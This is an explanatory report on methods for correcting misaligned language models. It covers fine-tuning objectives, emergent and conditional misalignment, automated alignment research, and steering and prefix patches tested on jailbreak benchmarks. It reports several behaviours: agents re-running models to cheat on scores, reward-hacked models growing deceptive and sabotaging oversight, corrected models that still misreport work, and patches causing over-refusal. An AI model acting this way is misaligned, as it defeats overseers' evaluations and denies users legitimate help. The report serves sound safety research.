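*A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) automated most of this work. The system starts from a single example of bad behaviour. A language model proposes a hypothesis about what kind of request triggers the behaviour, then writes 20 harmful requests of that kind and 20 harmless ones that resemble them. It bases the next hypothesis on how often the target model failed on the earlier ones. Ten rounds produced 50 to 60 hypotheses for each failure. About 70% of the data went into training and 20% into a validation set built on the same hypotheses. The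 remaining 10%, the held-out test set, came from hypotheses that differed markedly from the rest.

### What each training objective changes

In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce the better reply. For a prompt $x$ and a reply $y$, the loss is

$$L_{\mathrm{SFT}} = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

which is the next-token loss from pretraining, counted only over the tokens of the reply. A token to which the model gives probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one at 0.9 adds 0.11. The false report appears nowhere in the formula. Its probability falls only because the honest report takes up more of the total, and the old habit may return on a prompt unlike those in the training set.

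Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, pushes against the bad reply explicitly. It trains on pairs, each with a preferred reply $y_w$ and a rejected reply $y_l$ to the same prompt. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived the loss from the objective given earlier for preference training. The best possible model under that objective satisfies

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x),$$

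where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model and $Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt. Two replies to the same prompt share the same $Z(x)$, so it cancels when the formula compares their rewards, and the developer no longer needs a separate reward model. What remains is

$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right]\right).$$

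For one of Alder's pairs, with $\beta = 0.1$, the model and the reference are identical before training, so both log-ratios are zero and the loss is $\log 2$, or about 0.69. If training raises the log-probability of the honest report by 3 and lowers that of the false one by 2, the difference between the log-ratios becomes 5. Multiplying by $\beta$ gives 0.5, whose sigmoid is about 0.62, so the loss falls to about 0.47. The pair also has less effect on the weights, because the gradient includes a factor that has fallen from 0.5 to about 0.38. This factor is above 0.5 for pairs that the model ranks the wrong way round. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without this factor could make the model degenerate.

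Only the difference counts, so the loss would be the same if the honest report had *lost* 1 and the false one had lost 6. DPO can therefore make both replies less likely and shift the probability to a third reply that nobody chose. A researcher in the Anthropic study described below avoided DPO for this reason, citing a case in which preference training on a small set of pairs cut Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%.

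Reinforcement learning also trains the model on its own new attempts at the task. Alder-2 would run whole migrations in a test environment, and a grader would compare each final report with the database. The model could then learn steps that no example spelled out, such as running the check before writing the report, and the training would respond to new mistakes as the model's behaviour changed. This takes far more computing than the other two methods. It also depends completely on the grader. If a lax grader caused the false reports, Alder has to repair the grader before retraining.

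### Forgetting

A model trained for a long time on a narrow set of examples can lose unrelated skills, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. The usual protection is to mix ordinary examples into the training set. A3 recorded the target model's answers to everyday prompts before any correction and mixed them in, so part of the training taught the model to keep answering as it had before. It also trained only an adapter, a small set of added weights, and froze the original weights.

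The right amount of ordinary data is hard to guess, so A3 searched for it. Across 30 attempts, an agent adjusted the mix, the learning rate, the size of the adapter and the weight on each hypothesis. It aimed for a failure rate below 5%, a drop of no more than 1% on capability benchmarks, and as few refusals of harmless requests as possible.

This worked fairly well on Qwen-2.5-7B Instruct. The rate of sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) on an existing benchmark fell from 68% to 42%, and the model's score on a political neutrality test rose from 46% to 70%. Accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, barely changed. On A3's own held-out sycophancy test, the failure rate was 5.3%, just above the target, and the model handled 1.1% of harmless requests too defensively. The remaining 42% failure rate on the existing benchmark is more concerning, because its questions came from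 outside A3.

The system did much worse on Llama-3.1-8B Instruct, a model of nearly the same size. When Zhang and colleagues trained it with the fixed settings they had tuned by hand for Qwen, its MMLU-Pro score fell from 46% to 12%, which is close to guessing on an exam with ten options per question. The agent avoided this drop only by using ordinary data for 85% of the training, and it then cut sycophancy by little more than two percentage points. The two models needed different training settings for the same fault. Zhang and colleagues advise developers to include safety examples in the general post-training data instead of adding another round of training to a finished model. Alder could do that for its next model, but a firm that has only downloaded the finished weights couldn't.

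### Ten failures in five small models

The drop in harmful actions after Mythos 5 can't be credited to any one fix. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, published by Anthropic in August 2026) compared small open-weight models before and after hundreds of different corrective runs. AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 designed those runs.

Chen and colleagues studied ten failures. For each one, they picked whichever of five models had the most room to improve. The models had between two and seven billion weights.

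| Target model | Failures to correct |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | Sycophancy; prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in a document or tool result); reward hacking (exploiting a stand-in for the real goal) |
| Phi-4-mini | Jailbreaks (helping with a harmful request in disguise); privacy violation |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Power seeking; hallucination (claims that a given source doesn't support) |
| Gemma-2-2B | Deception (saying under pressure what the model otherwise treats as false) |
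| Olmo-3-7B | Social bias; concealing uncertainty |

Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a shared literature survey, proposed a method, wrote it up before seeing any results, and submitted its code to a monitor. If the monitor approved, the agent trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one GPU and sent the weights to a separate evaluator. The rules barred training on benchmark questions or on text from a stronger model, so that any gain had to come from the method and not from copying a better-behaved model.

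Three to five benchmarks measured each failure. For each benchmark the evaluator worked out how much of the gap to a perfect score the training had closed, and then took the geometric mean of those fractions. If a method closes 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1 of the gap on three benchmarks, its score is

$$(0.8 \times 0.5 \times 0.1)^{1/3} \approx 0.34,$$

whereas the ordinary average would be 0.47. If the weakest result drops from 0.1 to zero, the score drops to zero as well. An agent therefore couldn't win by fixing one benchmark and ignoring the others.

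The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, according to Anthropic's summary. In all ten cases, the top method also beat the untrained model on a held-out benchmark that the agents never saw. Chen and colleagues then chose one leading method per failure by its held-out score and repeated the training on a larger model, 1.8 to 4.7 times the size. The gains persisted, which is evidence that the method works on another model, since each larger model was trained separately and received no weights from the small one.

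They also tested the chosen methods with Petri, a tool in which one model invents scenarios and converses with the target over several turns while a judge scores the worst behaviour from 1 (safe) to 10. Petri wasn't used to select the methods, so it is the cleanest test in the study. The corrected models did better on almost every failure, though sometimes by much less than on the benchmarks. The agents closed more than 80% of the benchmark gap on deception, but the winning method lowered the three-turn Petri score only from 7.5 to about 5.7, under 30% of the way to a perfect 1. A method from the middle of the leaderboard did just as well on Petri.

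#### Several tests and the right objective

To find out why the methods generalised, Chen and colleagues reran the prompt-injection search with one benchmark instead of several. The winning method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark and 2% on another, but widened the gap on a third by 12%. A larger repeat on jailbreaks, in which three teams each optimised for a different benchmark, produced almost no average gain on the tests a team hadn't seen. So if Alder trained against a single test of migration reports, the model could easily pass that test and still misreport other work.

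The sycophancy experiments tested whether the data or the training objective mattered more. Agents limited to supervised fine-tuning closed at most 6% of the gap, even when they could build any data they liked. This rose to 18.7% when they could also use a penalty that trains the model to match a teacher's whole distribution over next tokens. The teacher is another copy of the same model. In one version, it answers the plain question, and the student has to give the same answer while a user pushes a mistaken view. Agents with no restrictions reached 26.4%, mostly by first shifting the teacher's internal activations away from sycophancy. Each figure comes from a single search on one small model, so the ranking might not hold elsewhere.

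#### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 proposals from 28 people who had worked on AI safety for an average of two and a half years. Each person could spend up to eight hours on an idea. The proposals covered seven of the ten failures. The best automated method scored higher than the best human idea on all seven, passing it after 6.4 hours on average.

The comparison favours the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The humans submitted a written idea and never saw a result, while the agents tried about 150 methods per failure and revised them as scores came in. The highest of 150 noisy scores will also tend to overstate how good the winning method is. The agents seem to have noticed this, since 26 of the 39 cheating attempts that the monitors confirmed consisted of running the same model again in the hope of a higher score. Anthropic's summary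 reports that the agents closed 85% of the deception gap and the humans 20%, but the human figure is the average of six proposals. The agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human proposal.

#### What the checks could miss

A method failed the capability check only if the corrected model's 95% confidence interval on any of three benchmarks was entirely below the original model's. With 200 to 300 questions per benchmark, a model could lose up to about 11 to 13 percentage points and still pass. Instruction-following scores fell in all ten main runs, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The mathematics score fell by 10 points in the reward-hacking run.

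Instruction-following dropped in all ten runs. Each drop is within its margin of error, but if the training had no real effect and the runs were independent, the chance of ten drops would be about one in a thousand. The runs weren't fully independent, because they shared five models and the same 200 prompts, but the training probably did make these models somewhat worse at following instructions. The study also didn't test whether the corrections survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which developers would need to know if they correct a model partway through post-training.

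### Correcting a checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8

In a separate trial, Chen and colleagues tested whether a weaker model could correct a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8, a saved copy that had gone through some supervised training on alignment but not most of Anthropic's production alignment training. Sonnet 5 could change only the training data and had to address all ten failures at once. The evaluator rejected any version that got significantly worse on any of them, refused more harmless requests, or showed more awareness that it was being tested.

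Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best closed 65% of the gap to a perfect Petri score, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. It used about 2,400 examples made from simple templates and public datasets, while published recipes for open-weight models use hundreds of thousands of preference pairs or more. Anthropic calls the solution roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure, which presumably has to achieve many things that this audit doesn't measure.

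The 65% also needs some discounting. It is the best of more than 50 scores on the same kind of audit that the search was trying to improve, so it lacks the independent check that Petri provided for the small models. The checkpoint had also learned a good deal from its earlier training. The trial suggests that a few thousand well-chosen examples can substantially improve a large model on a known set of failures, but it doesn't show that they could replace the rest of production training.

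### When one fix causes another problem

Retraining a model to remove one failure can worsen another that nobody is measuring. To look for this, Chen and colleagues ran teams of twelve agents for a week each on two larger models, GLM-4-32B and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, and used Petri to score ten kinds of harm together. Small trade-offs were common. On GLM-4-32B, 135 of 340 submissions got worse at refusing to help with harmful projects while improving elsewhere. Large trade-offs were rare, and 116 submissions improved on all ten kinds of harm.

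The more serious trade-off was with helpfulness. The highest-scoring submission for GLM-4-32B scored 48, while the best one that passed every check scored 21.6. On self-harm, for example, the first closed 58% of the gap and the second closed 13%. But the higher-scoring submission also refused more harmless requests, and over-refusal accounted for 69 of the 73 rejections in that run. On Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, the four submissions with the highest raw scores refused too much and had become worse at arithmetic. A developer that measured only harm would have picked these models and counted the extra refusals as safety improvements.

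Alder-2 could avoid all false reports of success by never reporting success. Alder therefore needs to test the corrected model on migrations that succeed as well as those that fail, and compare it with the old model on ordinary requests unrelated to databases.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Training a model on a narrow task can also change seemingly unrelated behaviour. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on coding requests paired with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions about other subjects, which they called emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, by Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), reports the same result from training on bad advice in eight fields, including law, health and car maintenance. A GPT-4o trained on wrong car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for ways to make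 money quickly.

Reinforcement learning can produce the same effect without bad replies to imitate. Wang and colleagues also trained OpenAI's o3-mini with a grader that rewarded inaccurate answers, and it became broadly misaligned. In a case closer to Alder's, they rewarded a model for cheating on real programming problems. It gave no malicious answers on their main test, but it became more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight. A lax grader on office tasks could plausibly do more harm than the false reports that led Alder to investigate.

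In their explanation, a model learns to imitate many kinds of character during pretraining. Using a tool that splits a model's activations into separate features, they found one that responds to the speech of morally dubious characters. Fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens this feature, because such a character is more likely to give bad advice, and this also brings out the character's other habits. Artificially raising the feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and lowering it suppressed the misalignment in the fine-tuned versions. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar features in four open-weight models and traced them to web pages about villains and domination.

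#### Differences between model families

Some models are far more prone to this than others. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open-weight models on each of 13 harmful datasets and tested them for eight kinds of bad behaviour outside the subject of the training. If a model shows a behaviour at rate $r$ before training and $r'$ after, its score for that behaviour is

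$$\Delta = \frac{r' - r}{1 - r},$$

the share of the remaining room for bad behaviour that the training used up. The averages ran from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B down to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Ministral also lost almost seven points of capability, so some of its apparent misalignment may be plain incompetence. Qwen3.8-27B may owe its score to its unusual architecture, because the adapters that the researchers trained could reach only part of the machinery that passes information between tokens. It might be less resistant to a method that changed all of its weights.

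Domingues and colleagues saw no clear link between emergent misalignment and model size, but *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) did. Of the 12 open models it trained on insecure code, only two showed consistent emergent misalignment, and both had more than 200 billion weights. The largest model in the Domingues benchmark has only 70 billion weights, so the benchmark couldn't have shown an effect that begins above 200 billion. Most of its datasets also weren't code, and its own insecure-code models gave no misaligned answers on the short question set that Betley's group introduced.

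A single overall rate can obscure large changes in particular behaviours. The same insecure-code models had become noticeably more discriminatory, but the short question set did not detect this. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on those questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one of the eight behaviours, most often deception. Deception increased on average in every model.

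Domingues and colleagues also trained models on the same prompts with good replies, and these models showed almost no broad misalignment. This may be the most useful result for a corrective run, because it suggests that narrow training on correct answers is fairly safe in this respect. The danger is bad answers that slip into the training data. Wang and colleagues saw misalignment appear when 25% of the health advice in a training set was subtly wrong, but for code, this took 75%. The feature for dubious characters was already more active at 5%, when the ordinary tests still showed no misalignment.

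#### Preventing it during training

Schreiber and Goldstein suggest stopping training early. They saved copies of each model throughout training and found that the model usually learned the task before it became misaligned. In the seven runs that produced misalignment, the last clean copy had learned 93% of the task on average, though only 75% in one run. They counted a copy as clean if a statistical test found no significant difference from a control model, which does not show that there was no difference.

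Developers can also block the internal features during training. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) describes a penalty that suppressed emergent misalignment for one pass over the data but failed when training continued. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that removing the relevant directions, instead of penalising them, still suppressed the misalignment after a second pass.

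### Reversing it with little data

Wang and colleagues found that the damage was easy to undo. They took the GPT-4o model that had been trained on insecure code and trained it on correct code. After 35 steps, or about 120 examples, misaligned answers had fallen to 0.1%. Training on correct health advice instead reduced them to 0.5%, but the resulting model still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on correct code. On a wider set of tests, some behaviours hadn't returned to normal even after 180 steps.

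Part of this ease may come from features of the data other than its content. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) alternated good and bad financial advice in training Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. At first the model seemed to recover within 40 examples and then to resist a second round of bad advice. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and the model no longer resisted the second round. They studied only one model, so Wang's result on GPT-4o may well stand, but anyone repeating it should match the lengths of the good and bad answers.

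Whether a reversal works can also depend on which abilities the harmful training weakened. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes a corrective task that reduced misalignment after training on risky financial advice but not after training on bad medical advice. The financial training had slightly weakened the ability that the task exercises, while the medical training had improved it. Training the model to recognise its own writing, a skill that every harmful dataset had weakened, helped in every case.

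The most worrying result is that retrained models can pass the standard tests and still give misaligned answers when a prompt resembles the data that first misaligned them. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found this in *Conditional misalignment* after training GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. Asking for the reply as a piece of Python text, for instance, could bring the misaligned answers back. Mixing good and bad data from the start had a similar effect. A GPT-4o model whose training set was 90% insecure code gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time on plain questions, and 25% of the time when instructed to reply as Python text.

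Ten thousand examples is more than 80 times what Wang and colleagues needed to bring ordinary test results back to normal, so more data of the same general kind may not solve this problem. Further training is still worth doing, because it often reduced the misbehaviour even when the cue was present. But Alder would have to test its corrected model on prompts that resemble the tasks its lax grader scored, with the same tools, file layouts and request for a closing summary. If Alder tested only on ordinary conversation, a model that still misreports migrations could pass.

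## Small patches that leave most of the model unchanged

A patch is narrower than retraining because it only adds a small set of parameters to the model or changes a few existing ones. A developer can often make a patch within hours and remove it if it causes problems. A patch can still do a lot of damage, because a very small change to a model can alter its replies to many requests.

Developers and researchers mostly use four kinds of patch. A learned prefix changes the model's input, a low-rank adapter changes how its layers process the text, a steering vector shifts the activations as they pass between layers, and a direct edit rewrites information stored in the weights.

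### Learned prefixes

A language model first turns each token into a list of $d$ numbers, called its embedding. Ordinary instructions have to consist of real tokens, but a learned prefix doesn't. It is a matrix $P$ with $\ell$ rows of $d$ numbers, which the software places in front of the embeddings $E_x$ of a request $x$. Each row takes the place of a token without having to match any word. Training adjusts only $P$:

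$$P^* = \arg\min_P \; -\sum_{(x,y)} \log p_\theta(y \mid [P; E_x]),$$

where $y$ is the reply the developer wants and the model's own weights $\theta$ stay fixed.

Llama-2-7B represents each token with 4,096 numbers, so a 50-row prefix contains 204,800 numbers, about 0.003% of the model's parameter count. Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025) used prefixes of this length as safety patches in *Patching LLMs Like Software*. Training a prefix requires access to the model's weights, because the developer has to calculate how changing the prefix would change the output. Whoever runs the model must also be able to insert embeddings directly, which a text-only interface doesn't allow.

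### Low-rank adapters

For a weight matrix $W$ with $m$ rows and $n$ columns, a low-rank adapter uses

$$W' = W + BA,$$

where $B$ has $m$ rows and $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows and $n$ columns, and $r$ (the rank) is a small number such as 16. Only $A$ and $B$ change during training. If $W$ is 4,096 by 4,096, an unrestricted change to it would involve 16.8 million numbers, while a rank-16 adapter has 131,072.

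Developers usually attach adapters to matrices in every layer. They can run the adapter beside the original matrix, which takes extra time for every token, or merge the two by calculating $BA$ once and adding it to $W$. Merging removes the extra time, but the original matrix is lost unless somebody kept a copy.

### Steering vectors

A steering vector leaves the weights alone and changes the activations. If $h$ is the activation at some layer, always-on steering replaces it with

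$$h' = h + \alpha u,$$

where $u$ is a direction associated with some behaviour and $\alpha$ sets the strength. To find a direction for refusal, a developer can run the model on the same prompts twice, once followed by the start of a refusal and once by the start of a compliant answer, and calculate the direction along which the paired activations differ most. This requires no training of the model, only access to its activations and a search for a good value of $\alpha$.

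Always-on steering also pushes harmless requests towards refusal. Conditional steering tries to avoid this with a gate:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,\mathbf{1}[s(h) > \tau]\,u.$$

The score $s(h)$ measures how closely the activation matches a second direction, which is computed by comparing harmful prompts with harmless ones. The bracket equals 1 if the score is above the threshold $\tau$. Otherwise it equals 0, and the model handles the request unpatched.

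*PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues, 2026) compared both methods with two more elaborate ones. AlphaSteer adds $\lambda D h$, where the matrix $D$ is built so that $Dh$ is close to zero for harmless prompts and close to the refusal direction for harmful ones. AdaSteer adds two vectors and adjusts their strengths for each prompt. One vector pushes towards refusal, and the other cancels that push on requests the model should answer.

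### Direct edits and unlearning

Direct editing relies on the finding that certain layers store facts as pairs of keys and values. For the fact of who is president of the United States, the key $k$ is the activation at the last token of "United States". Multiplying $k$ by the layer's weight matrix $W_0$ gives a value, which later layers use to produce the president's name. To change the fact, the developer searches for a value $v$ that makes the model produce the new name, then changes the matrix so that multiplying $k$ by it gives $v$.

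The matrix also holds other facts, so the edit has to balance two goals. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, write this as choosing the change $\Delta$ that minimises

$$\lambda_1\|(W_0+\Delta)K - V\|^2 + \lambda_2\|(W_0+\Delta)K_0 - V_0\|^2,$$

where $K$ and $V$ hold the new keys and values, $K_0$ and $V_0$ hold the ones to preserve, and the two $\lambda$s set their relative importance. The solution is a formula:

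$$\Delta = \lambda_1 (V - W_0K)K^\top\left(\lambda_1 KK^\top + \lambda_2 K_0K_0^\top\right)^{-1}.$$

For a single edit with both $\lambda$s set to 1, let $C = K_0K_0^\top$ and $s = k^\top C^{-1}k$, which is large when the new key $k$ is unlike the stored ones. The edit moves the layer's output for $k$ a fraction $s/(1+s)$ of the way to the new value, so $s = 9$ gives 90%. For any other key $k'$, the output moves in the same direction by $k^\top C^{-1}k'/(1+s)$ of the distance between $k$'s old output and its new value. The edit therefore also unintentionally changes the outputs for subjects with similar keys.

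Alder's false reports don't fit this method well because they have no single subject with a key to edit. But researchers have tried similar repairs on skills. *Mind the Gaps* (2026) describes a method that repairs coding failures by changing 16 neurons for each token of the answer. A text-similarity score on unrelated code fell by 0.14% and 2.03% on two larger models, and by 4.11% on the small MiniCPM5-1B. The small model has fewer neurons in each layer, so the same 16 make up a larger share. The researchers had also chosen the settings using the larger models.

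Unlearning aims to remove material instead of replacing it. It would be exact if the result matched a model retrained from scratch without that material, but this costs too much for large models, so developers settle for similar behaviour. They usually train the model to minimise

$$L = L_{\mathrm{forget}} + \lambda L_{\mathrm{retain}}.$$

In the simplest version, gradient ascent, the forget term is the log-probability of the unwanted text, so minimising it makes that text less likely. The retain term is the ordinary training loss on text the model should still handle well. A gentler version, negative preference optimisation, uses only the part of the DPO loss that applies to rejected replies, and makes smaller updates as the unwanted text becomes less likely. Unlearning can change every weight, so it is a small patch only in that each weight moves very little.

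| Patch | Size on a model of 7 to 8 billion weights | Work needed to make it | Extra running time | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned prefix | 0.2 million numbers | 1.7 hours of training | 2.5% | Stop inserting it |
| Low-rank adapter | 2.5 million (rank 1) to 40 million (rank 16) | 2.0 to 2.3 hours of training | 22.5% to 24%, or none after merging | Detach it, or restore the original weights after merging |
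| Always-on steering | About 65,000 numbers for 16 layers | Collecting activations and searching for a strength | Very little | Switch it off |
| Direct edit | Changes to a few matrices | A short search for each new value, then a formula | None | Restore the saved matrices |
| Unlearning | Up to every weight | A training run | None | Restore the saved model |

The times for prefixes and adapters come from Arif and colleagues' tests on Llama-2-7B. The running time for adapters presumably applies to unmerged ones.

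### A prefix trained to imitate a safer model

Arif and colleagues wanted a way for developers to fix a released model before the next major version. Their method, safety policy patching, requires text generated by a reference model that already behaves better, but not that model's weights.

They first trained the prefix by supervised fine-tuning to reproduce the reference model's replies. They then used DPO, with the reference model's reply as preferred and the unpatched model's reply as rejected. For toxicity, they kept a pair only if a classifier rated the preferred reply as acceptable and clearly less toxic than the rejected one. Both stages were necessary, because fine-tuning alone left the model fluent but almost as toxic as before, while DPO alone reduced toxicity but damaged the writing. Starting the prefix from the embeddings of a short safety instruction left a toxic rate of about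 18%, compared with 66% when it started from random numbers.

The table gives failure rates in percent. The toxicity rate is the share of prompts for which at least one of 25 replies is toxic. The bias rate is the share of sentences containing gendered words. The harmful-request rate is the share of 320 requests that receive an unsafe answer.

| Failure | Model | Unpatched | Written instruction | Prefix | Reference model |
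|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic text | Llama-2-7B | 99.2 | 83.1 | 12.5 | 46.7 |
| Toxic text | Llama-3-8B | 98.3 | 89.1 | 45.8 | 35.8 |
| Toxic text | Aya-23-8B | 96.7 | 90.3 | 12.5 | 16.7 |
| Gender bias | Llama-2-7B | 29 | 28 | 1 | 0 |
| Gender bias | Vicuna-7B | 31 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Gender bias | Vicuna-13B | 33 | 32 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful requests | Gemma2-9B | 68.0 | 40.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Harmful requests | Mistral-7B | 70.0 | 57.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
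| Harmful requests | Llama-3-8B | 68.0 | 28.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The prefix beat a written instruction in every row, usually by a wide margin. The size of the improvement is uncertain, because Llama-2-7B with a toxicity prefix had toxic rates of 18.3% and 43% in other runs from the same study.

The effect on general ability also varied by model. The toxicity prefix lowered scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, by 0.6 points for Llama-2-7B, 0.1 for Llama-3-8B and 5.4 for Aya-23-8B. Aya's score on computer-security questions fell from 66% to 52%.

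Some of the best results may reflect a change in surface wording more than a real repair. On Vicuna-13B, the prefix removed every gendered word from the output, but a measure of the model's underlying preference for male or female pronouns fell only from 0.45 to 0.43, compared with 0.14 for the reference model. In the study's published examples, the patched Vicuna-7B gave almost the same continuation to a sentence about a friend who likes grey as to one about a friend who likes collecting things, describing both friends as social, outgoing and eager to learn.

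The perfect scores on harmful requests need similar caution. Responses from the patched models and their references had the same perplexity (a measure of how predictable the text is to another model) to four decimal places in all three cases, so both probably gave the same stock refusal every time. Arif and colleagues didn't test harmless requests, so a prefix that made the model refuse everything would have scored just as well.

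Arif and colleagues also trained low-rank adapters on the same toxicity data. A rank-16 adapter reduced the average worst-case toxicity by 73%, compared with 69% for the prefix, but it had almost 200 times as many trainable parameters. A rank-1 adapter matched the prefix's 69% with about 12 times as many parameters as the prefix. The prefix file took up 4.71 megabytes, compared with 13 gigabytes for the whole model, so a customer could download it in under a second. They compare the prefix's 1.7 GPU-hours of training with about 96 for the reference model, but the prefix saves that computing time only if a suitable reference model already exists.

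### PatchBench and the requests near a failure

A patch should also work on rewordings of the prompt that revealed the failure, and it shouldn't make the model refuse harmless requests that look similar. Canesse and colleagues built PatchBench to measure both.

The researchers began with 27,870 prompts from 37 public collections of jailbreaks. After removing duplicates and unsuitable items by hand, they gave the remaining 15,314 prompts to eight open-weight models from four developers, which produced 122,512 replies. WildGuard, a safety classifier, classified 6,380 of these as unsafe replies that answered the request. For each of the eight models, the researchers ranked these failures by having a language model compare them in pairs and judge which reply was more harmful. They then read the top 200 for each model and kept 50, for a total of 400 confirmed failures.

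For each failing prompt, they generated 29 related prompts. Nineteen kept the harmful purpose but changed the wording, language, punctuation, capitals or spelling. Five kept the structure of the request but made it harmless, and five used its alarming words in a harmless question. A perfect patch would score 100 on two measures. The harmful-neighbour score is the percentage of the original prompt and its 19 harmful variants that the model refuses. The harmless-neighbour score is the percentage of the ten harmless prompts that the model doesn't refuse.

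The table shows the harmful-neighbour score first and the harmless-neighbour score second. Four of the models are small, and the fifth, Llama-4-Scout, has 109 billion weights.

| Model | No patch | Always-on steering | Conditional steering | AlphaSteer | AdaSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B | 40.1 / 98.6 | 95.6 / 66.8 | 82.5 / 82.4 | 92.5 / 94.2 | 87.9 / 84.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 32.2 / 99.2 | 89.9 / 63.2 | 67.5 / 91.4 | 73.2 / 95.8 | 77.2 / 96.0 |
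| Llama 8B | 31.2 / 97.1 | 88.4 / 47.8 | 81.5 / 70.8 | 87.7 / 73.8 | 88.5 / 65.3 |
| Gemma 4B | 18.2 / 98.8 | 87.1 / 28.4 | 58.5 / 76.8 | 65.8 / 94.8 | 87.6 / 86.7 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 18.0 / 98.6 | 62.5 / 94.5 | 44.6 / 94.6 | 79.7 / 74.8 | 73.6 / 84.2 |

Unpatched models already refused some of the harmful variants, because a small change of wording sometimes made them refuse. Every method raised the harmful-neighbour score and lowered the harmless one, but the balance depended heavily on the model. Always-on steering blocked most harmful variants on both Qwen 3B and Gemma 4B, but its harmless-neighbour score was 66.8 on Qwen and only 28.4 on Gemma, which means the patched Gemma refused about seven in ten harmless requests.

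The ranking of methods also changed from model to model. AlphaSteer looks like the clear choice on Qwen, but on Gemma it let through about a third of the harmful variants, and AdaSteer did much better. Always-on steering was the least selective method on all four small models, but on Llama-4-Scout, AlphaSteer caused the most refusals of harmless requests.

Even for a single method, the right strength, $\alpha$, varied widely between models. The researchers tuned it separately for each small model and settled on 0.25 for Mistral, 0.4 for Llama, 2.22 for Qwen and 550 for Gemma. Differences in the size of the models' activations probably explain much of the variation. A developer who copied the setting from one model to another could easily get no effect or unreadable output.

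The harmless-neighbour score counts any reply that isn't a refusal as a success, even a bad one. When three people checked 202 of WildGuard's labels, they found that it had missed more refusals than it had wrongly reported, so the true harmless-neighbour scores are probably slightly lower than those in the table. The methods also benefited from settings that Canesse and colleagues tuned on other prompts of the same types as the test prompts. A developer dealing with a new failure may not have such prompts.

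#### Why general tests miss the damage

Conditional steering on Llama 8B lowered the MMLU score by 0.07 points, from 68.28 to 68.21, and the harmless-neighbour score by 26.3 points. On Gemma 4B, it lowered the MMLU score by 0.52 points and the harmless-neighbour score by 22.0 points. Someone who looked only at MMLU would have concluded that the patch had almost no side effects.

This is unsurprising given the gate's design. If the gate opens on only one exam question in a thousand, the patch can't lower the exam score by more than 0.1 points, even if it makes the model answer all of those questions wrong. The gate opens far more often on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

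In other cases, scores fell more on MMLU than on harmless neighbours. AlphaSteer on Gemma 4B lost 4.0 points on harmless neighbours and 10.2 on MMLU, while AdaSteer on Mistral 7B lost 3.2 and 11.9. Developers therefore need both kinds of test, as they do after retraining.

The patches also blocked different kinds of harmless requests. With AlphaSteer, Llama 8B mostly refused harmless requests that had the same structure as a harmful one, even without the alarming words. With conditional steering, Gemma 4B's refusals depended more on the words.

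#### How far the failures overlap

PatchBench's 400 failures come from 309 different prompts. Of these prompts, 241 appear in only one model's list of failures and 68 appear in two or more, usually two. The types of failure also differ between models. Hacking accounts for 58% of Llama 8B's failures, weapons for 54% of Gemma 3 12B's, and crime, fraud and abuse for 54% of Qwen 3B's.

This suggests that developers should look for failures in each model separately, but it overstates how different the models are. Each list contains only the 50 failures the researchers considered most serious. A prompt missing from a model's list may still have made that model fail, but with an answer that was less harmful or ranked lower.

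### When one model needs several patches

A developer that can make patches quickly will soon have several for the same model. Arif and colleagues' own results on Llama-2-7B contradict their description of their prefixes as easy to combine.

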